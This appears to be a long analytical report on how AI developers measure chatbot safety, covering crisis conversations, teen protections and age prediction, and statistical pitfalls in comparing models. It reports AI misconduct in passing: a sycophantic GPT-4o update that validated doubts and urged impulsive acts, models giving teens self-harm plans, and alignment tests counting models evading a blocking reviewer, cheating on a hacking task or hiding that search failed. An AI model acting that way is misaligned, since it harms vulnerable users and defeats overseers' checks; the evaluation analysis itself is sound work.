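A language model can simulate a user in despair, but it is hard to check that it behaves as a real person would, particularly over weeks. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) argue that current safety benchmarks often miss risks that develop over the course of therapy. They gave their simulated patients thoughts and emotions that change during a session, and tested six AI agents as therapists for alcohol use disorder. Each model's replies also shape the conversation, so no two models face quite the same test. These differences partly reflect what the test is meant to measure, because a model that calms a user early makes the rest of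 the conversation easier.

### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of the company's users show signs of crisis. It also reports how far a 3 October update reduced "undesired" answers, meaning those that fall short of the company's guidelines.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
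|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in live use, against the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

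With roughly 800 million weekly users, the figure The Decoder used, about 1.2 million people (0.15%) would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and about 560,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot. For example, a detector might catch 90% of the messages about suicide and wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the others. If 500 messages in a million are really about suicide, it would flag 450 of them and about 1,000 other messages. Counting the flags would then give an estimate of 0.145% instead of the true 0.05%. These error rates are invented, and the real detector's could be better or worse, so such estimates are best read as orders of magnitude.

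The reported reductions in undesired answers differ partly because they come from different comparisons. The automated test, like the Production Benchmarks, uses conversations chosen to make OpenAI's models fail, which favours the newer model. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on different conversations and found smaller improvements. By their ratings, the new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o about psychosis and similar conditions.

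The most troubling number in the table is the 27% for the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used by default from August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when that model launched. The system card published at launch therefore could not have revealed the weakness. OpenAI ran the tests on the model afterwards and now includes both in its standard testing before a release.

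### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already had a more public failure of this kind. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In a 2 May post, the company wrote that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

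OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The update did well in the company's prepared evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results.

One suspected cause was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the signal probably rewarded agreement and weakened the training that had limited it. The live trial missed the fault for the same reason, because it measured whether users liked the model.

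OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release, even when measured results look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers who simply talk to the model, and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training GPT-5. On a prepared set of conversations, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early live trials, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These results are good evidence of progress on sycophancy. Yet the same model scored 27% on the mental health test two months later, so training it to flatter less evidently did not teach it how to respond to a user with delusions.

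### A repair in the app

Conversely, a developer can find a problem in testing and release the model with a correction outside the model itself. Anthropic (2026) reported "some regressions" in the model's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm in its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It judged that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them and said it was working on a training fix for future models.

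Anthropic deserves credit for putting this in the summary at the front of the card. A system prompt is also quick to change, which matters when people are at risk. But the correction is in the app's system prompt, so it doesn't reach a companionship app that runs on Fable 5 through the API, whose users may be lonelier than average. The same card describes the model's overall performance on user wellbeing as similar to that of earlier models.

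A prompt may also be a weaker remedy than further training. OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by withdrawing the update and changing the system prompt, but it later wrote in the GPT-5 system card that prompts have a more limited effect on a model's answers than further training does.

ChatGPT also differs from its bare models because it can switch between them during a conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch is temporary and happens message by message. A user in despair may therefore get an answer from a model other than the one they chose, and the chosen model's test scores won't apply to that answer.

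### What counts as a good answer

All these scores are meaningful only if someone knows how a chatbot should respond to a person in crisis. Refusing makes sense when a user asks for a way to hurt themselves, but a refusal alone may leave them feeling rejected. Referring them to a crisis line can connect them with someone who can do more than a chatbot, but the technology newsletter Platformer points out that people can easily ignore the referral. Continuing the conversation may keep a frightened person company until the worst has passed, though it may also teach them to come back to the chatbot next time instead of calling anyone.

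Under OpenAI's guidelines, ChatGPT should refuse the dangerous part of a request, try to calm the situation, and encourage the user to contact friends, family or professionals. One sample answer responds to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It takes the fear seriously, states plainly that no outside force can do this, suggests breathing exercises and lists people to contact. It then offers to keep talking and asks what feels most frightening. A clinician might consider that question good care, or worry that it invites the user to go further into the delusion with a chatbot.

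Clinicians disagree about such cases. More than 170 of them worked on the October update, and when they rated the same answers as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two raters who each marked a random 80% of answers desirable would agree 68% of the time.

OpenAI can reply that disagreement between raters doesn't invalidate the comparison between models, and may even hide part of the improvement. Suppose every rater misjudges a random 15% of answers. Two raters would then agree about 75% of the time, in line with OpenAI's figures. If the old model gave bad answers 40% of the time and the new one 10%, these raters would report 43% and 22%. They would measure a fall of about 49%, when the true fall was 75%.

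That defence works if the raters are making mistakes about a question with a right answer, but not if they hold different views of good care, for example on how long a chatbot should keep talking to someone who is suicidal. More ratings won't settle that disagreement, and answers will score higher when they match whichever view the company wrote into its guidelines. OpenAI recruited the outside clinicians who reviewed those guidelines, and the same group helped write the ideal answers.

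The tests also don't measure what happens to the user. A model that replied to every message with only a hotline number would probably break no policy and so score 100%. To learn whether users were better off, a developer would have to follow up with them after the conversation and ask very private questions at a very bad time.

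## Teen protections, age prediction and parental controls

The best-known lawsuit about a chatbot and a user in crisis concerns 16-year-old Adam Raine. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts. He killed himself in April 2025, and in August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the complaint accuses them of distributing a defective product that gave a minor detailed suicide instructions, putting profits before children's safety, and failing to warn parents of known dangers.

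In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed Raine's "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also argued that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats. OpenAI said Raine had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help. The logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's version. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

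Whether or not the misuse argument succeeds in court, it is a poor defence of the product's safety. Terms of service are rules for users, and a desperate teenager is unlikely to read them. OpenAI tests whether its models refuse such requests, so it evidently expects people to make them. The argument about Raine's history is more serious, because it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot.

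The case was still open in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) listed it among the legal actions facing the company. By then there were many others, including seven new suits that Thubron counted in California in November 2025 alone. Another suit was brought for the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. A state court consolidated it with a dozen others against OpenAI, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

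### How minors became the public test of safety

In September 2025, Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing on chatbots. So did the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. When researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds the same year, ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026).

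That same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits, what they tell parents, and how they make money from users' engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the orders did not require any company to change its product.

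OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Knutsson, in *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*, listed both the FTC's inquiry and the Raine suit among the pressures on the company. OpenAI did not publish its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18 until August 2026, in *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, a year after the Raines sued.

Many parents who ask whether a model is safe now mean safe for their child, and the scores for adult users in a system card don't show that. A 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, found that more than 70% of American teenagers had turned to AI chatbots for companionship, according to The Korea Times.

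### Three kinds of protection

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for teenagers' accounts within ordinary ChatGPT. There are three different kinds of protection, which fail in different ways.

| Protection | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to treat minors differently | Refuse or soften answers that an adult would get | Find out who is a minor, or contact anyone outside the conversation |
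| Age prediction | Extend teen protections to someone who gave a false birth date | Improve the answers a teenager then receives |
| Parental controls | Limit hours and features, and alert a parent | Protect a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's |

The trained behaviour covers both content and tone. OpenAI's rules for teenagers are stricter than those for adults on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. The model should not engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In August OpenAI added that it should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the model also shouldn't call itself a friend.

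ChatGPT for Teens also has app features such as break reminders and a Study Mode that guides pupils through homework instead of giving them the answers. These may be useful, but homework help doesn't protect a child in crisis.

A lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, shows why it matters which protection failed. It is one of three announced on 16 October by Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings cases against technology companies. Habib died on 22 April 2026, three months after OpenAI began predicting users' ages. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's allegations that ChatGPT reinforced his troubling ideas about life and death although it was aware of his age, and that nobody alerted his parents after he asked it about ending his life, 23 days before he died.

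If the allegations are accurate, the model's replies and the lack of an alert were more direct failures than any mistake about his age. But mentioning an age in a conversation doesn't necessarily change an account's settings, so age prediction could have failed too.

### Astra's tests for users under 18

OpenAI tested Astra against its rules for teenagers in six categories:

- sexual content
- emotional reliance
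- eating disorders
- self-harm
- gore
- age-restricted goods and services, and dangerous challenges or activities

The test cases are among the hardest OpenAI could derive from real use, and some are adversarial. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI says it built the teen rules into Astra's post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior, and this probably explains some of the improvement.

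The cheaper GPT-6 Sol also beat its predecessor in all six categories. GPT-6 Luna improved in five and did slightly worse on self-harm, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results matter because many teenagers presumably don't pay for the flagship.

These tests ran with teen-account protections on, unlike the main tests on harmful requests. The scores therefore apply only to users whom OpenAI has identified as teenagers. They don't cover a 14-year-old who registered as an adult and whom the age predictor missed, because that user gets a different configuration.

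The overall rate of safe answers to minors depends on three quantities. Let d be the share of minors' conversations that take place on teen accounts, s₁ the share of answers that are safe with teen protections on, and s₀ the share that are safe with them off. Then

safe answers to minors = d × s₁ + (1 − d) × s₀

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT answers 95% of minors' hard requests safely with teen protections on and 70% with them off. If it recognises only half of minors, 17.5% of its answers to these requests are unsafe. Training the model to answer 98% safely with the protections on would lower that to 16%, while recognising 90% of minors would lower it to 7.5%. In this example, a better age predictor would help far more than a better score on the under-18 tests.

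An outside benchmark supports the idea that models treat users differently when they know the user is a child. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, from the child-safety project korabench, tested each model normally and again after telling it that it was talking to a child of a specific age. Every model improved, by 26 points on average. The gain was 27 points on physical and legal safety but only 14 on psychological and emotional safety, the area closest to the lawsuits. Knowing the user's age seems to help less where families most want it to, although the psychological scores may have had less room to rise.

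### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and said the EU would follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. It considers the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident or lacks information.

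Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed users its system predicts are minors in ChatGPT for Teens, even if they gave an adult's date of birth. Their accounts stay active and show no ads. Predictions can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT normally for months may be moved to teen settings. They then get an email and a prompt to verify their age.

An outside company, Persona, verifies users' ages. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Users who decline can keep using ChatGPT with the protections on.

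OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect", but neither its January announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. To judge how well the system works, a reader would need to know the share of minors it misses, the share of adults it wrongly flags, and the share of users who are minors.

If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, an age predictor that catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults will miss 10 minors and restrict 45 adults. Those adults make up a third of the 135 flagged accounts. The table shows two other hypothetical settings for the same users.

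| Setting | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of minors, flags 1% of adults | 30 | 9 | 11% |
| Catches 90% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Catches 97% of minors, flags 15% of adults | 3 | 135 | 58% |

The share of adults among those flagged also rises when fewer users are minors. With 50 minors in 1,000 instead of 100, the middle setting would flag about 45 minors and 48 adults. A company could therefore truthfully say that its predictor catches 90% of minors even though most of the people it restricts are adults.

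A developer has to decide whether it is worse to flag an adult as a minor or to miss a minor. A wrongly flagged adult loses some content and features until they verify their age with a selfie through Persona. A missed minor gets the adult product, which OpenAI has been making less restrictive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, age prediction followed an announcement that adults would get access to some content that ChatGPT previously restricted for everyone. Missing a minor does more harm as restrictions on adults are removed. Age prediction could therefore make identified teenagers safer while leaving misidentified ones worse off than before OpenAI separated teenagers from adults.

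### What an outside test found

*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026 by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, was much less favourable than OpenAI's own results. The institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It asked OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens for now and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could offer them a safe experience (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

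The institute is not wholly disinterested, since Common Sense Media campaigns on children's use of technology. The institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation and companies whose products it evaluates, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. This funding gives it some reason to be lenient, which makes a harsh verdict harder to dismiss.

Some protections worked, such as ChatGPT's consistent refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But it gave no crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute, with help from child and adolescent psychiatrists, had judged one necessary. ChatGPT also continued to express feelings, preferences and moods, which OpenAI's new rules forbid. Testers could get finished homework by choosing "Show me the answer" in Study Mode.

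Age prediction did badly in a test described in The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. Testers registered accounts as adults and, over a week, sent 982 prompts with signs that a teenager was writing. They mentioned middle school, puberty and homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

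The result is less conclusive than it looks, because OpenAI predicts age for each account, so the relevant sample size is the number of accounts rather than the 982 prompts. If the testers used ten accounts, a predictor that caught a quarter of all minors would still have missed all ten about 6% of the time. OpenAI's system also relies on patterns over time, which a week may be too short to show. Still, it is hard to see why the system should need a longer record for a user who says they are 13, particularly as OpenAI says it chooses the safer setting when in doubt.

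To check whether parental alerts worked, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents' accounts, in some cases for up to an hour. The parents received no alerts. Parents were alerted only about much older accounts on which testers had built up weeks of sensitive conversations.

OpenAI may have set a high bar to limit false alarms. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 150 of them show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the proportion OpenAI estimated for all its users in 2025. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would send 120 justified alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Some parents would question teenagers who weren't in crisis, and parents might soon ignore the alerts. Waiting for weeks of evidence reduces these mistakes, but the system then can't help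 a teenager whose first crisis comes in the first week.

These findings don't contradict OpenAI's scores for Astra. Even if every finding in the institute's report is correct, Astra could be better than Sol in all six categories. The institute tested the whole product on free and paid accounts, and it ran about half its prompts before 18 August, when Astra was not yet available. OpenAI's tests compare two models on its own rules for teenagers and don't cover age prediction or alerts.

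OpenAI published more favourable figures in October, but they concern how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026), the company said teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row. The low average is reassuring about the typical teenager, but 2% of a million teenagers is 20,000, and the lawsuits are about unusually intense or vulnerable users.

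### Admitting teenagers or keeping them out

Anthropic requires users of claude.ai to be adults and has been developing ways to detect and disable the accounts of minors, which also requires guessing ages. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses access to Claude, whereas on ChatGPT they lose only some content and features. That gives Anthropic a reason to flag fewer accounts, which would mean missing more minors. The adult rule covers only Anthropic's own app, so other companies can build products for young people on Claude if they add suitable protections.

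In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove its riskiest feature, open-ended chat, for users under 18 by late November, starting with a daily limit of two hours. Teenagers could still use its characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories. This goes further than training a model to be careful, because teenagers can't drift into a dangerous conversation if the app doesn't offer open-ended chat. But the rule depends on knowing which users are under 18, and those who lose a companion may be upset or look for a replacement elsewhere.

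Meta gives teenagers Instagram accounts with tighter limits on content, chat and privacy than adults have. In October 2025, it said it would let parents switch off their children's private chats with AI characters, and early in 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to those characters while it worked on a new version. Google offers its chatbot, Gemini, to children through accounts that parents manage, and parents can turn it off. In August 2026, Google also made Gemini available in Google Classroom, where schools manage the accounts and parents may have less say.

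OpenAI's main argument for admitting teenagers is that they will use chatbots anyway. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Axios that without a safe version, "they're going to go to a less safe model experience". This is plausible, and Anthropic's adult rule does nothing for the teenagers it turns away. But the argument works only if the teen version is safer than the alternatives, and the institute's findings put that in doubt. OpenAI could support its argument with evidence of how often teenagers come to harm on ChatGPT compared with other chatbots.

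The companies' rules also affect what their safety claims cover. OpenAI can publish a score for how its models behave with teenagers, while Anthropic mainly claims that teenagers shouldn't be using its service. Neither company's average score on adult requests would show which approach protects more children.

### Privacy, evasion and the burden on parents

Age prediction requires a company to analyse the habits of every user, including adults. An adult can avoid this only by verifying their age, which means giving Persona a selfie or an ID. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This limits what a hacker could steal, but adults who object to the analysis must still hand over something more sensitive to stop it.

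Checking everyone's ID would avoid the analysis and most of the guesswork of age prediction, but it would intrude much more on privacy, and some adults have no accepted document. Asking users for their birth date reveals little about them, but children can lie. Age prediction is a compromise between the two, and a reasonable one if it catches enough minors, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell whether it does.

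Teenagers can also get round the protections by using an adult's account. OpenAI designed the protections around accounts rather than devices, so a parent and child with separate accounts can share a tablet and each get the right version, but a child who uses the parent's account gets the adult one. Verified accounts make this easier, because OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on them and won't notice that the user has changed.

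OpenAI can fairly answer that a protection doesn't have to stop everyone. A teenager who starts using ChatGPT for homework and has a bad night months later probably didn't plan a way around its rules in advance. A default that applies automatically could make a real difference for that teenager. This makes the institute's findings more worrying than clever evasion, because its testers said they were 13 and still got the adult version.

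Parental controls work only if the parent and the teenager both opt in. Parents can then set quiet hours, adjust some features and receive alerts in a limited number of high-risk situations, which since August have included some related to eating disorders. They can't read the conversations, which protects teenagers' privacy and may make them more willing to opt in. This privacy matters most for a child who is afraid of a parent. But teenagers don't benefit if their parents never hear of the controls or are part of the problem.

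Tom Siegel, who runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, said in the Indian Express report that the burden "should be with its maker, not parents". OpenAI seems to agree. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told the Associated Press that the aim is to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls". By that standard, parental controls should be an extra protection, and the product should be judged on how safe it is for a teenager whose parents haven't set them up.

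Controls that don't work as parents expect can also do harm, because a parent who relies on alerts may watch less closely. If alerts depend on weeks of warning signs, as the institute's tests suggest, a parent who links the accounts today and gets no alert can't conclude that the teen is fine.

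## Baselines, test sets and comparisons between companies

In most launches, the company that calls its new model safer also chooses the model it is compared with. OpenAI measured Astra's gains on the teen tests against its own GPT-5.6 Sol, using cases it had picked and rules it had written. Most of the scores in the preceding sections come from comparisons like this. This is a natural way for a developer to check its progress, but the size of the improvement, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the company sets up the comparison. Outsiders usually can't repeat it because they don't have the prompts.

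### Which older model

The usual baseline is the company's previous model, but which model counts as "previous" varies. In August 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT had been using. In September, Sol was the baseline for Astra, and by November Astra was the baseline for GPT-6.2. Each choice is reasonable, but someone who wants to know how GPT-6.2 compares with the ChatGPT of the previous spring would have to combine the comparisons in several system cards.

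Whether Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 shows an improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5, from July, but less than in Mythos 5, from June. It included both comparisons in the summary at the front of its system card.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives two baselines in one part, an automated audit in which a testing tool pressed each model to cooperate with misuse. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

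| Setting | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Tasks with tools | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| With a system prompt that encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

Grok 4.20 did better than Grok 4.1 in two of the three settings, but better than Grok 4 in only one. If xAI had published only the comparison with Grok 4.1, the new model would have looked like a clearer improvement than it was.

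In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scored better. He considers sycophancy the clearest case. Google could defend either baseline, since 3.8 Flash is the newer model and 3.1 Pro belongs to its larger Pro line, but switching between them is harder to defend.

Even a little freedom to choose the baseline can make a new model look safer. Suppose one new model and two older ones are equally safe, and their scores differ only by chance. The new model will score better than any single older model on about half the measures. If the company can compare it with whichever older model did worse on each measure, it will score better on about two thirds. Publishing both baselines for every measure would remove the problem and add only one column to the table.

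### Scores that change while the model stays the same

Scores from older system cards may not be a reliable substitute for the baseline a company chooses. OpenAI warns that because policies, graders and datasets change, scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable to these most recent results". Anthropic similarly notes under many of its tables that figures for earlier models differ from those in past cards "due to routine evaluation updates".

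Updating a test can change a model's score substantially. OpenAI published Astra's alignment tests on 3 September and ran slightly updated versions of five of them later that month. One measures how often a model tries to get round an automatic reviewer that has just blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate was 5% on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one, an increase of nearly half. In another, which tempts a model to cheat on a hacking exercise, Sol's rate rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. Astra made no attempts in either version of either test, so the ranking did not change.

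A third test gives the model a question that needs a web search, with the search tool switched off, and counts how often it fails to admit that it couldn't search. At launch, OpenAI put Sol's failure rate at about ten times Astra's. By the end of September, the rates were 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of about 49. Part of the jump may be chance, because when the smaller rate is close to zero, a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot. When OpenAI gave Astra various time limits instead of its maximum reasoning setting, Astra failed between 2.5% and 3.3% of the time, which would put the ratio between 24 and 31.

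Companies sometimes change what a benchmark measures, too. In an earlier card, OpenAI scored its Production Benchmarks by checking whether the model's output broke its policies. For Astra, it also checks the model's actions. A model could therefore do worse on the newer measure without behaving any differently.

Developers also replace tests. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic replaced its influence operations test with one that has 16 scenarios and stricter marking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published five weeks after Astra's launch, includes tests absent from Astra's card, such as MentalHealthBench and Blocker Deception. Developers have good reasons to change their tests, but the changes make a company's safety record hard to follow over several years.

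The most reliable comparison is between models in the same table of a model card, because the developer has normally run them on the same version of the test. Even then, the older model may not be the version the company launched.

### Tests built from an older model's failures

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both are run on the same test on the same day. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks and fixed jailbreak prompts both target the weaknesses of the company's older models, so a newer model can look better only because its weaknesses are different.

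Suppose models A and B each face 2,000 harmful prompts, half about drugs and half about hacking. A fails 60% of the drug prompts and 5% of the hacking prompts, while B fails 5% of the drug prompts and 60% of the hacking prompts. Both fail 32.5% of all the prompts, so neither is safer overall.

The developer of A now wants a harder test, so it keeps only the prompts that A failed. That leaves about 600 on drugs and 50 on hacking. It then runs both models on these 650 prompts.

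| Test | Failure rate, A | Failure rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 prompts | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| The 650 prompts that A failed once | 55.8% | 9.2% |

B now seems about six times as safe as A. Most of the hacking prompts, where B is weakest, have dropped out of the test because A rarely failed them. Selecting prompts this way can even reverse a ranking. If B failed 10% of the drug prompts and 70% of the hacking prompts, its overall failure rate would be 40%, worse than A's, but it would fail only about 15% of the selected prompts.

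A also does better when it is run on the selected prompts again. It failed all of them the first time, because the developer selected prompts that A had failed, but it failed only 56% on the second run, because some of the original failures were bad luck. If a company compared a new model with the older model's original failures instead of rerunning the older model, the new model would look even better.

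The developer could avoid the bias by keeping every prompt that either model failed. In the example, that would leave about 1,240 prompts, split evenly between drugs and hacking, and each model would again fail 32.5% of them. The developer could also sample prompts without checking which models failed them, but would then need a very large sample to find enough rare failures.

How much the choice of test cases favours Astra depends on which models' failures OpenAI used. The Production Benchmarks date from mid-2025, before Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol existed. If the cases still come mainly from that period, they are failures of models older than both, and need not favour Astra over Sol. If OpenAI has since added cases that Sol handled badly, they do favour Astra. OpenAI refers only to "our existing models", without naming them. The jailbreak set more clearly favours Astra. OpenAI said it expected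 low refusal rates on these prompts because they were designed to break earlier models, and GPT-5.5 and Sol were among the models with low rates.

### OpenAI's partial answers

OpenAI discloses how it built these tests. Without that disclosure, nobody outside the company could point out the bias.

Half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra. This does little to reduce the selection effect, because those prompts were also aimed at past GPT models. The adaptive attackers reduce it more, since they search for weaknesses in the model being tested. Astra also did better than its predecessors against them.

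OpenAI also built several alignment tests after Astra had finished training, including the one with the automatic reviewer, so Astra can't have trained on them. But their designers presumably knew how Sol tended to misbehave, so the tests could still be especially hard for Sol. OpenAI designed the hacking exercise after the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It says it repeatedly revised another test to bring out bad behaviour. If the testers tried each revision on Sol, the final version will be fitted to Sol's weaknesses.

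OpenAI's simulation of its own employees' coding work is less open to this objection. The company reran tens of thousands of ordinary tasks with the new model, rather than tasks chosen because an earlier model had failed them, and compared the new model's misbehaviour with the old model's.

### Relative and absolute changes

The same result can sound large as a percentage and small as a count. In that simulation, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model it released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol on 50,319 coding tasks. It reported about 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, with 42 for GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

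| Way of stating it | Result |
|---|---|
| Relative change | 36% fewer flags |
| Rates | 0.131% down to 0.083% |
| Absolute change | 0.048 percentage points |
| Tasks per flag avoided | about 2,100 |
| Tasks without a flag | 99.87% up to 99.92% |

All of these are true. The relative figure is useful for choosing between two models for the same work, while the absolute figure is more useful for deciding whether to let either of them work unsupervised. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a year would avoid about one flag every two years by using the better model, and one that runs a million a month would avoid nearly 500 a month.

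Relative changes based on small counts are also imprecise. If flags occur independently of each other, the 95% interval for the 36% reduction runs from about 6% to 57%. GPT-6 Sol is probably better on this measure, but it could be only slightly better or more than twice as good.

The same change can also look different when reported as a success rate instead of a failure rate. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's harmless response rate through the API as "almost two percentage points below" that of Opus 5. It could have said that Fable 5.1 gave about 46% more harmful answers. In these examples, OpenAI led with a relative figure for an improvement and Anthropic used an absolute figure for a decline, and each choice made the company's result look better. Both companies published the underlying numbers, so readers can check.

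### When a difference is too small to count

Two scores with margins of error need a margin for the gap between them. If the margins are m₁ and m₂ and the two results are independent, the margin for the difference is

√(m₁² + m₂²)

A gap smaller than this could easily be due to chance. The table applies the formula to four of Anthropic's comparisons, assuming the company's margins are 95% intervals.

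| Test | Fable 5.1 | Older model | Gap | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests, API | 94.67% ± 0.73 | Opus 5: 96.34% ± 0.16 | 1.67 | 0.75 |
| Needless refusals, claude.ai | 0.34% ± 0.06 | Opus 5: 0.47% ± 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Long conversations on child safety, API | 84% ± 6 | Mythos 5: 89% ± 5 | 5 | 7.8 |
| Long conversations on self-harm, API | 60% ± 14 | Mythos 5: 54% ± 14 | 6 | 19.8 |

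The models clearly differ on harmful single requests. On needless refusals, their intervals overlap slightly, but the gap is still a little larger than its margin of error, so overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. Neither gap on long conversations is large enough to show that the models differ.

Comparable scores on this test aren't evidence that two models perform equally well. Anthropic's margin of error of 14 points suggests a test of only about 50 conversations. The company would need about 1,060 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 54%. With about 50, a model could get noticeably worse at talking to suicidal users and Anthropic could still accurately describe its performance as comparable.

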